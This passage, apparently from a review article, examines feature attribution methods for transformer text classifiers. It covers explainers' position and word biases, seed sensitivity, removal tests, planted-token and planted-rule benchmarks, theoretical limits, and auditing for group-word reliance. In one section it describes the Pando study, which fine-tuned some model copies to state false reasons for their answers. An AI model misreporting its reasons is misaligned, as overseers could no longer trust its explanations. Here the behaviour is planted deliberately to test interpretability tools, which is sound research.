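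ModernBERT generally showed more word preference and less position preference than BERT. Average word preference rose from 0.05 for BERT to 0.15 for ModernBERT on the data with "the" and "table", and from 0.19 to 0.29 on the distinct marks. Average position preference fell from 0.30 to 0.06 on the distinct marks, but was 0.31 for both models on periods and commas.

Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between preferring certain tokens and preferring certain positions. Some of the trade-off comes from the data itself, because an explainer that always selects the first token of a random sequence will select every punctuation mark equally often, and one that always selects the semicolon will select every position equally often. A very strong preference of one kind therefore limits the other, although both can be weak.

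How the models encode position may also matter. BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, while ModernBERT encodes relative positions inside the attention step. Kamp and colleagues had suggested in advance that relative encoding might reduce position preference. The results are consistent with this, but the two models also differ in size and training data, so the experiment can't show whether position encoding caused the difference.

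### Explainer, model or seed

A classifier trained on random labels still computes its output from the input tokens, and that output may be most sensitive to the first token. The plain gradient would then measure sensitivity correctly, even though the first token carries no information about the label.

The plain gradient's position preference on the distinct marks is 0.44 with BERT and 0.05 with ModernBERT. For this explainer, Kamp and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their data rule out other sources and that the preferences should therefore come from the explainer. The numbers better fit the idea in their paper's title, that explainer, model and seed jointly produce a preference.

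The training seed affects these preferences considerably. For positions, the average distance between two seeds was 0.26 on BERT and 0.21 on ModernBERT. The pooled distributions' average distance from uniform over the three datasets was 0.27 on BERT and 0.17 on ModernBERT. Two training runs of the same model therefore differed from each other about as much as the pooled result differed from having no preference.

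A randomisation test ruled out sampling noise as the cause of the differences between seeds. This supports the idea that individual classifiers produce lopsided explanations, but it can't show that different seeds are lopsided in the same direction. Pooled distributions that stay far from uniform are the evidence for a shared preference, and they clearly do so for the plain gradient on periods and commas.

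### Sentences that state causes

The second experiment in the study uses real sentences on subjects such as climate change and traffic congestion. Half of the inputs join three sentences that each state a cause, the other half join three that state none, and the classifier has to tell them apart. Each group of three appears in all six possible orders, so every sentence appears twice in each position. If one sentence has the strongest signal and order makes no difference, the top token should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence.

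BERT and ModernBERT both score above 0.98 on F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, so their predictions are worth explaining. LIME on BERT mostly selects causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT also selects some causal verbs, along with punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "temperature".

The distances between seeds were small, from 0.03 to 0.15. LIME varied least, and the two versions of Integrated Gradients varied most on BERT. Kamp and colleagues point out that the low values are partly due to the coarser scale, which has three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions.

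On BERT, the top token fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially when no sentence stated a cause. The explanations for BERT generally showed this preference, so it may well come from the classifier. Other preferences depended on the explainer. For ModernBERT on causal inputs, the distance from uniform was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. Partition SHAP showed the strongest preference on causal inputs for ModernBERT, and Integrated Gradients showed the strongest for BERT. The plain gradient did worst on the random sequences but was not the worst for either model on these inputs.

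### Whether the odd one out is wrong

In both experiments, the explainer furthest from the others was usually also the most biased. This held for positions in the random sequences in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for words in four. Kamp and colleagues suggest that an explainer with anomalous results may be more likely to be unreliable.

In all six cases, the explainer furthest from uniform is also the one furthest from the rest. That explainer is the plain gradient in five of the six, so the cases amount to little more than one finding. Some of the link is also geometrical, because if most explainers are close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will normally be furthest from the others too.

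The link between being unusual and having a strong position preference does not hold for the second most unusual explainer. On ModernBERT with periods and commas, LIME ranked second, with an average distance of 0.31 from the others, but had the weakest position preference of all six. The same was true of Integrated Gradients on BERT with the same data. Both stood out because most of the other explainers shared a position preference that these two largely lacked.

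The evidence therefore justifies only a closer look at an explainer that disagrees with the others. It covers only the top token, for six explainers and two encoders with 110 and 149 million parameters. It does not justify settling disagreements by majority vote, because nobody knows in advance whether the explainers in the majority share a preference for certain words or positions.

### What changes when only the seed changes

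Retraining a model on ordinary text can also change which kinds of words an explanation highlights. For *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained the French transformer CamemBERT 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared models whose accuracy did not differ significantly. The correlation between these models' explanations was about 0.15 on one text and about 0.4 on another.

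Three models trained with different random seeds all classified one news article correctly, but their explanations differed. For two of the models, the explanation stressed punctuation and conjunctions, while for the third it stressed "parties", "government" and "the European Union". Someone who saw only one of these explanations might conclude that the explainer favours punctuation, or that it is good at finding political content.

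*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021), however, reports that retraining had only a limited effect on the scores, though the effect was larger for longer sentences.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, offer a reason results differ. They trained RoBERTa 200 times on ten-word sentences in which one name, "John" or "James", decided the class. Explanations from 100 equally accurate models were nearly identical and gave a high score only to the name. When the researchers replaced "James" with random words, the absence of "John" became the only sign of the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7.

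That is still far from random, and part of the pattern remained stable. Without a marker, the highest average scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. BERT's lean towards the last sentence was also strongest for texts without causes. Position preferences seem to be most visible when the text has few informative words, though the two studies used different explainers and models.

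A harsher test keeps the text the same but changes the model so much that a good explanation should change too. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained four transformers on four datasets, each with two sets of starting weights for the layers on top of the pretrained network. They also replaced those top layers in a trained model with random ones. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the top quarter of tokens. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.14.

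| Explainer | Another seed | Random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Randomizing the classification layers changed the plain gradient's top tokens no more than retraining did, so its ranking must depend largely on the layers below, whatever the class. Those lower layers kept their weights and may have learned something about the task, so the overlap in top tokens doesn't prove the ranking is meaningless. The gradient methods also scored tokens by vector length, which has no sign, whereas randomizing the classification layers can reverse the sign of a KernelSHAP score. This may explain some of KernelSHAP's drop in overlap.

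### Nouns, determiners and full stops

On natural text, the explainers favour different word classes. In the 2024 study of DistilBERT and sentence pairs, Kamp and colleagues counted the classes among each explainer's four highest-scored tokens. Partition SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient selected much the same classes as the human annotators. Input×Gradient and the two versions of Integrated Gradients selected more punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is").

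Of the 36 comparisons between explainers in different groups, 25 were statistically significant, while none within a group were. Integrated Gradients × Input fell between the two groups. The plain gradient is in the same group as the two perturbation-based methods, so the groups don't match the explainer families.

About 10 percent of the tokens the second group selected were punctuation. Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model uses full stops as evidence, because nearly every input contains two of them whatever its class. They suggest that these explainers may identify the area around a signal but miss the right token.

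A simpler possibility is that Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients have no preference among tokens, and only seem to favour punctuation because the other explainers avoid it. Two full stops make up 8 to 10 percent of a text of 21 to 24 tokens, so tokens drawn at random would include about as much punctuation as these two methods select. This would fit the earlier finding that both methods agreed with other explainers on this model at about the level of chance.

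Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 two-word phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Partition SHAP and LIME had each selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99 percent of them. In about half of those cases, Input×Gradient selected the determiner. These results show a strong preference for nouns in the plain gradient but hardly any preference in Input×Gradient, because choosing between the two words at random would give a similar figure. Kamp and colleagues instead interpret them as evidence that both methods have systematic preferences, which differ from each other.

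### Agreement on phrases

To measure agreement on phrases, Kamp and colleagues divided each sentence pair into short, non-overlapping phrases, about 15 for 24 tokens, and counted a phrase as selected if an explainer selected any of its tokens. In their 13-token example from earlier, most explainers chose at least one token from "are standing" and one from "are unloading".

Comparing phrases is useful because the effect of "are unloading" on the output may not belong to any one of its tokens. Explainers that divide a joint effect differently can give the largest share to different tokens in the same phrase. Counting the phrase as a unit removes that disagreement, but it also makes agreement by chance more likely, which accounts for most of the measured improvement on DistilBERT.

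Comparing explainers by phrase hides which word each one ranks highest within a phrase, and sometimes that word is the whole explanation. In "Great movie for a great nap!", the top two tokens are the two "greats" for Partition SHAP and "nap" and "movie" for the plain gradient. The explainers share no top token, but they agree perfectly at the phrase level because each selects one token from "Great movie" and one from "a great nap". Partition SHAP's attribution suggests that the model reacts to the word "great", while the gradient's suggests that it takes "nap" into account.

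The loss can be just as serious for sentence pairs. If one sentence mentions two dogs and the other three, the contradiction lies in the numbers, and an explainer that selects "dogs" misses it. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a modifier over its noun can matter greatly in some tasks. Phrase agreement also does not account for the sign of an attribution, because it records only whether an explainer selected a phrase.

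*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from speech transcripts, compared Integrated Gradients with Partition SHAP. Both highlighted discourse markers, traces of the transcription process and words that describe the picture shown to the speaker. However, they often gave individual words different scores, and gave some words opposite signs.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, scored whole sentences and found that their rankings were generally steadier across training seeds than token rankings. People also labelled texts more accurately when they saw highlighted sentences than highlighted words. Sentence scores help only with texts of several sentences, and they don't show which words in a sentence the model used.

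Merging tokens into phrases after scoring them also can't recover how the words interact. Sarpong and Commey regard these interactions as the main difficulty of attribution for language, since the meaning of a sentence depends on them. They point to methods that score combinations of words directly. For "a great nap", such a method could in principle give separate scores to "great", "nap" and the effect of having both, which neither a list of token scores nor a highlighted phrase provides.

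## Whether tests can show which explainer is right

Nobody can look up how much each token contributed inside a transformer, so researchers usually test explainers indirectly. They remove the tokens an explainer ranks highest, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Some newer tests instead train models on rules the researchers chose, which gives them a known answer to check the explainers against.

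### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common removal scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, credit to DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked tokens, and let $v(S)$ again be the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T_k)$$

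Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the top $k$ tokens are removed, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only those tokens are kept, so a lower value is better, although the name suggests the opposite. Studies usually average each score over several values of $k$.

The four-token model $0.5a + bcd$, which outputs 1.5 on the full text, shows how the scores behave. SHAP ranks $a$ first and the other three tokens tied behind it, while occlusion ranks those three above $a$.

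| $k$ | SHAP order: comprehensiveness | Occlusion order: comprehensiveness | SHAP order: sufficiency | Occlusion order: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

On average, SHAP's order does better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But occlusion's order has better comprehensiveness at $k=1$ and better sufficiency at $k=3$, so either explainer could come out ahead in a study that reported only one $k$.

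No ranking of these tokens gets the best sufficiency at every $k$, because the best single token to keep is $a$, but the best three to keep are the other three. The tests measure the joint effect of a set of tokens, which a list of single scores can't always represent.

The best ranking for comprehensiveness puts $b$ first and $a$ second. Partition SHAP gives those two tokens equal scores, so it would reach the maximum if the tie were broken in favor of $b$. That result would depend on an arbitrary tree that happened to pair $a$ with $b$.

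### Tests built like the explainers they judge

At $k=1$, comprehensiveness is the occlusion score of the top-ranked token. Occlusion ranks first the token for which this score is largest, so no other explainer can beat it if the test and the explainer use the same placeholder. A win for occlusion at $k=1$ is therefore no evidence that occlusion is right.

The guarantee ends at $k=2$, as the table shows, but deletion methods keep an advantage. Suppose a sentiment classifier tends to predict "negative" when the input contains many mask tokens. SHAP scores computed with mask tokens include that bias, and so does a test that removes tokens by masking them. A gradient method has no information about the mask token, so it scores lower on the test for failing to predict the effect of a token that wasn't in the text.

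Infidelity, another common score, is even more similar to the explainers it is used to test. Shilpika and colleagues describe it as the squared error between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change, averaged over many random perturbations of the input. LIME and KernelSHAP choose their attributions by minimising a weighted error of much the same kind. A linear regression fitted to the test's own perturbations would get the lowest infidelity possible for any set of attributions, whatever the model. Like an explainer, a test has a neighbourhood, and by the no-free-lunch theorem an explanation that fits one neighbourhood can fail on another.

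Removal scores can also fail to reveal a strong position preference, as happened with the plain gradient in the random-label experiment of Kamp and colleagues. The tests still seem defensible for ordinary classifiers, which have learned their task. A classifier trained on random labels has no real evidence to lose, so the choice of which token to remove may make little difference to its output.

### SHAP against attention and gradients

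*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* reports both tests on BERT classifiers. It ranked tokens by absolute score, replaced the top 10, 20 and 50 percent with mask tokens, and averaged the results. The table gives comprehensiveness first, then sufficiency. Grad-SAM multiplies all attention weights by their gradients, setting negative gradients to zero. The method in the next column does the same with only the attention weights from the classification token to each word.

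| Texts | Random scores | Grad-SAM | Classification token only | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Long film reviews | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| News topics | 0.02 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.16 |

SHAP beats Grad-SAM in every comparison. On news topics it also beats the method that uses only the classification token, and on short reviews the two tie. On long reviews the two tests rank them in opposite order, with SHAP better on sufficiency but clearly worse on comprehensiveness.

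The paper argues that SHAP should do well because it uses the whole model, while the other methods assume that attention carries most of the relevant information. That is plausible, but circularity could also explain SHAP's lead. The paper also reports exact Shapley values for reviews of up to 15 tokens, computed with the same mask token as the tests. Those values scored almost exactly as well as SHAP, at 0.215 and 0.216 for comprehensiveness. Repeating the tests with another way of removing words would help separate the two explanations.

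The test removes tokens with the largest absolute scores first, which puts SHAP at a disadvantage. SHAP gives a large negative score to a token that counts strongly against the predicted class, so the test removes that token early, which raises the output instead of lowering it. The attention methods have no negative scores, so this mostly doesn't affect them.

The result also provides little evidence about gradient methods in general, because every gradient-based explainer in the comparison combines gradients with attention. The comparison does not include Integrated Gradients or Input×Gradient.

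### Failures of language models

Tan and colleagues applied a removal test to 60 cases in which a language model had produced a wrong token. They ranked the input tokens with each of three explainers and counted how many top-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token.

| Explainer | Tokens masked on average | Cases in which the error disappeared |
|---|---|---|
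| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

CP-LRP, the repair by Ali and colleagues, holds the attention weights constant. Both LRP methods did clearly better than the plain gradient and differed little from each other. Fewer than two tokens is impressive, since even the benchmark with the shortest prompts averages 54 tokens per prompt.

The numbers need some care because the test only requires the model to rank another token above the original one, and that token may be wrong too. Masking an important word can also disrupt the model's output without showing why it made the mistake. The cases were unusually clean because Tan and colleagues kept only failures where they could identify an alternative token that corrected the answer. On three of the four benchmarks, about a fifth of the failures met this condition. The comparison excludes occlusion, LIME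 and SHAP, so it ranks only gradient methods and their relatives.

Tan and colleagues also give an example in which a user asks for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model writes "In the land of thy golden halls," with a comma at the end. The plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while the LRP methods highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues infer from this that the plain gradient is less faithful. But they are judging the methods by which words ought to matter, which is a test of plausibility. A model that ignored the ban on commas might well have relied on "Shakespearean".

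They also report that AttnLRP puts 52 percent of its total score on the top ten content tokens, compared with 44 percent for the plain gradient. This concentration makes a list easier to read, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that gave the whole score to the first word of every prompt would be even more concentrated.

Shilpika and colleagues did include both families. They compared LIME, occlusion, Input×Gradient, GradientSHAP and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, on six small language models. They also tested their own score, and report that in most cases it was better than the others or close to them. But they used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank six methods. The design is also partly circular, because their score measures how the probability of a fixed response changes when other tokens replace a prompt token, and their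 deletion test measures much the same thing.

### Unequal amounts of removed text

Some "soft" tests use the scores themselves instead of the ranking. They keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and set it to zero otherwise. This makes it possible to evaluate the scores of all the tokens without an arbitrary cut-off.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this. An explainer whose scores are high across the board keeps more of the text, and a text with more words left naturally gives an output closer to the original. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores then came second of eight methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. (In the soft versions a higher value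 is better on both tests.)

Their correction raises all of an explainer's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Squaring the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, lowers their average from 0.60 to 0.42 and leaves their order unchanged. Every explainer then keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

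They applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. The comprehensiveness results were still odd. On short film reviews, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods on one model and the second highest on the other. Since random scores can rank first, the test is measuring something besides the quality of the explanation, perhaps how much scattered gaps damage a short text.

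The ranking of methods can also reverse between the two tests. These results are for one of the models on WikiBio, where it writes biographies. Value Zeroing is a perturbation-based method that sets a token's value vectors to zero inside the network.

| Explainer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.573 | 0.481 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.570 | 0.482 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.537 | 0.578 |
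| Value Zeroing | 0.456 | 0.765 |
| Random scores | 0.412 | 0.615 |

Whether the plain gradient or Value Zeroing looks better depends on the test. Of the nine methods, the plain gradient came first on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness, while Value Zeroing came first on comprehensiveness and beat only random scores on sufficiency.

Huang and Chan also introduced an explainer, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead over DeepLIFT, 0.919 to 0.887, comes entirely from a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the scores are far larger than elsewhere. DeepLIFT is very slightly ahead over the other four datasets. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the methods beat random scores only at values of $\pi$ above about one half, and that they don't know whether the rankings are wrong or the models need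 a lot of context.

They propose a second version of the test that holds the attention weights at their values on the original text. This separates a word's content from its effect on where the model attends. The second version would presumably favour explainers that also treat attention weights as constants, such as CP-LRP, so circularity is also a problem beyond deletion methods.

### Planted tokens

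Tests with a known answer avoid most of this circularity, because the training data determine what the explainer should find. In the planted-token test by Bastings and colleagues, an explainer succeeds if it ranks the planted tokens highest, however it computes its scores.

No method was best in every setting of the test by Bastings and colleagues. On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline did well at finding a single planted token in short reviews, but fell far behind LIME when the shortcut was a pair of tokens in a set order. Gradient length gave the most consistent results. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, which is sensible given how much the results varied.

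The success of gradient length is hard to reconcile with the removal tests, where the plain gradient did worst on the failures that Tan and colleagues studied. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models, texts and tasks differ. With a planted token, the explainer only has to find one decisive piece of evidence. In an ordinary review, many words each carry a little evidence, and a method that is good at finding one decisive word may still rank the weaker ones in the wrong order.

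Planting a shortcut also requires training a new model. The result applies to that model, and we can extend it to the classifier without the shortcut only if we assume that the explainer works equally well on both.

### Planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted whole rules in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy to answer yes or no from ten named fields. One task was to decide whether to buy a car, given facts such as its colour and horsepower. Each copy learned its own random decision tree, which used one to four of the fields and ignored the rest.

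The test measures whether an explanation helps predict the fine-tuned model's answers. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs, the model's answers to them, and one interpretability tool's output on them, then writes a possible rule behind the answers. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the model copies to give the true reason for each answer, a third to give a false reason that named unrelated fields, and a third to give no reason. If prompting a model is enough to reveal its rule, a tool that reads the model's internals may look useful without adding any information.

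The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly. The uncertainty is around two points either way.

| Information besides the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
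| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP is a gradient-based relative of LRP. The logit lens reads the network's middle layers as if they were the last one, and circuit tracing is meant to follow the paths by which internal features influence the answer. Gradient attribution was the only class of internal method that helped in all three conditions. Asking the models for their reasons worked best when the reasons they gave were true.

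The gains are modest. A program with no access to the model's internals searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, took a vote among them, and reached 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent. This matched the plain gradient, although the program had the advantage of searching only trees when the rule was in fact a tree.

Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. When the models gave no reasons, the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule rose from 61.6 percent without a tool to 73.6 with the plain gradient and 78.4 with RelP. Predicting an answer also requires the cut-off for each numerical field, such as the minimum horsepower, which an attribution doesn't contain. With trees that used four fields, every method predicted only 57 to 61 percent of the answers correctly.

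Zhong and colleagues then examined the scores for the five car fields that can take only two values. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the planted rule. Whether the field was in the rule explained a further 56 percent of the variation for RelP and 19 percent for the plain gradient, but at most about 2 percent for the other tools. The logit lens scores depended mainly on the field, whatever the rule. This is good evidence that the gradient scores reflected the rule the models had learned.

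*Pando* supports gradient attribution where extra queries are scarce, but it leaves open whether gradients beat LIME, SHAP or occlusion, because its main comparison includes none of the three. It compares gradients with other ways of reading a model's internals and with methods that use the model's answers or stated reasons. Occlusion would also need the model's output on altered inputs, and the test allows only ten answers.

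### Edits that someone might make

People often want to learn from an attribution how the model's output would change if the text were different, but neither gradient methods nor deletion methods measure this directly. Shilpika and colleagues describe Input×Gradient as assuming an infinitesimal change, whereas replacing one word with another makes a large jump in the embedding. Deletion methods do make large changes, but they produce texts that the model rarely or never saw in training. Huang and Chan concede that their own corrected tests have the same problem, since they still set embeddings to zero.

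A gradient score can therefore be exactly right about tiny changes but wrong about every edit a writer could make. A deletion score can be just as wrong about those edits, even when it is right about the masked text. Removal tests don't expose the deletion score's errors because they also use masked texts.

The score that Shilpika and colleagues propose compares the real token with the tokens that could have stood in its place. For a prompt $p$ and the model's response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

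$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)\, P(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and weights each candidate $w$ by the probability the model assigns to it in that position. The calculation uses no mask token, and unlikely strings have little effect on the result. It requires a very large number of model runs, one for every vocabulary token at every position.

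The researchers give one case in which the score predicted a useful edit. A prompt labelled a text as "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched, and the model gave a confused answer. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, so the response would have been more probable with the alternatives. The model's preferred alternative brought the word closer to "Sentence". When they used "Sentence" as the label, the model gave a more coherent answer.

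The score is close to zero for a token that the rest of the prompt makes very predictable, even if changing that token would change the answer. This matters for any test built on likely replacements. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.5 with the real token and 0.1 with the only alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes the real token 60 percent likely, the sum is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$, and the score is $\log(0.5/0.34) = 0.39$. If the rest of the prompt makes it 99 percent likely, the score drops to 0.008, although the response depends on the token just as strongly.

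That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the word added to the rest of the prompt, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether they can safely change the word. So although a test based on replacements avoids artificial texts, it still favours one meaning of "important" over another.

### What a list of scores leaves open

Some theoretical results suggest that better tests would not settle which explainer is right, because a single attribution contains too little information about a complex model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be, and keep those that make the observed prediction at the input $x_0$. From these, they keep only the functions that would also produce the same explanation there. The explanation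 is informative if this final set is less complex than the set that matches the prediction alone.

They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can match random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. For $n$ data points $x_i$ and random signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ it is

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

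An explanation can rule out many functions without lowering this number. If the remaining functions can still produce any pattern of outputs on other inputs, the explanation gives no information about the outputs on those inputs.

If all we know about a model is that it is differentiable, its gradient at one input $x_0$ doesn't restrict its outputs at other inputs. We can take any smooth function with the right output at $x_0$ and bend it inside a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it any gradient there, without changing it outside that region. This also applies to text, because real texts are isolated points in the space of embeddings, so the gradient at one review is compatible with any outputs on all the others.

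Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. For example, SHAP gives the four-token model $0.5a + bcd$ the scores 0.5, $1/3$, $1/3$ and $1/3$, and it gives the same scores to the additive model $0.5a + (b+c+d)/3$. Removing $b$ lowers the first model's output by 1 and the second's by $1/3$. A text of 20 tokens has over a million masked versions, and 20 scores can't determine the outputs on all of them.

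Both results depend on assuming little about the model. Gradients become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are small. Suppose a function of one variable has a slope of 2 at the input and its second derivative never exceeds 1 in size. The function must then rise by between 0.875 and 1.125 over the next half unit, so we can use the slope to estimate its values at nearby inputs. SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. An explanation can also become informative if it comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the input.

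The theorems concern tabular data, and a trained transformer is not an arbitrary differentiable function. Training may well make it smoother or simpler than the worst case, but someone would have to show this before relying on it. Günther and colleagues go further and call current explanations meaningless without assumptions of this kind. That seems too strong, because their definition concerns what an explanation reveals about the function as a whole. Occlusion shows exactly how the output changes when one word is removed from one text, which is useful even though it doesn't show what would happen in other texts.

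*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) shows that scores from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than random guessing at answering specific questions about a model, such as how it behaves near the input. The result applies to methods that satisfy completeness and score a sum of two models by adding up their scores for each, provided the set of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks.

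Three functions of one variable show why: $\min(x, 1)$, $x/2$ and $2x - 0.75x^2$. Each equals 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$, so completeness forces SHAP and Integrated Gradients to give $x$ a score of 1 in each case. But at $x = 2$ the first function is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling, so we can't infer from the score what a slightly larger $x$ would do.

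Running the model once more at $x = 2.1$ answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that once someone has stated concretely what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can do better than a more elaborate attribution. For example, one can check whether deleting any two words from a 20-word review would change the model's prediction by trying all 190 pairs.

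## What an audit with one explainer can establish

Suppose an auditor needs to find out whether a classifier that detects harmful comments relies on a word that names a social group. The auditor runs one explainer on a comment containing the word and flags the classifier if the word gets the highest attribution. Real audits are often this simple. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues observe that most applied studies still use a single attribution method and judge the result by eye.

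Suppose the classifier computes the harmfulness score $0.5a + bcd$, where $a$ is the group word. An auditor who uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients will find $a$ ranked first and flag the classifier, while one who uses occlusion or Input×Gradient will find it ranked last and let the classifier pass. All four results are correct, and more samples or integration steps would not make their rankings agree.

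The rule fails because "relies on" has several meanings, and ranking first doesn't match any of them well. The auditor may want to know whether the platform would have kept the comment online without the word. Suppose the platform deletes comments that score above 1.2. The full comment scores 1.5 and scores 1 without $a$, so it would have stayed online without the word, even though occlusion ranks $a$ last. If the platform instead deletes everything above 0.8, it deletes the comment with or without $a$, even though SHAP ranks $a$ first. In both cases, the auditor can find the answer by running the model twice, once with $a$ and once without.

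The auditor may instead want to know whether the classifier treats groups differently. To test this, the auditor can replace $a$ with another group's name. The score stays at 1.5 if the classifier adds 0.5 for any group's name, and falls to 1 if it adds 0.5 only for $a$. The four explainers give the same attributions in both cases, because they compare $a$ only with its absence, not with another group's name.

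Swapping the nationality in a comment about a country's history may turn the comment into nonsense, and two group names can differ in how common they are as well as in whom they refer to. But the auditor can read the edited comment and judge whether somebody might have written it, which is much easier than judging whether a kernel width or a vector of zeros is reasonable.

### Three claims that need different evidence

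An auditor may claim that a token affects a given output, that it matters most, or that the model does not use an attribute such as ethnicity.

A single attribution can support the claim that a token affects this output. A nonzero occlusion score proves that replacing the token with the chosen placeholder changes the output. A nonzero exact SHAP score proves only that adding the token changes the output for some selection of the other words, which may not be the full text. For example, two redundant words of praise each get a positive SHAP score, although deleting either one alone doesn't change the output.

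A score of zero is weaker evidence. Suppose the output is $a - 2ab$, so that the group word $a$ raises the output by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 when the word $b$ is present. SHAP averages the two effects and gives $a$ a score of zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does the same, because the slope with respect to $a$ falls linearly from 1 to −1 along the path. Yet deleting $a$ from the full text changes the output from −1 to 0, so an auditor who read the zero as "no effect" would be wrong about that text.

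Evidence can't support or refute the claim that a token matters most until "matters most" is defined. One attribution can show that a word has the largest SHAP value for a given logit and a given placeholder. If people drop those qualifications, another explainer can contradict their claim.

A single attribution cannot show that a model never uses an attribute such as ethnicity, because it covers only one of the texts the model might receive. A classifier can also pick up ethnicity from first names, places or dialect, so checking one word for the group is not enough. Testing many texts helps, but even if an auditor swaps the group name in 300 randomly chosen comments and no decision changes, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

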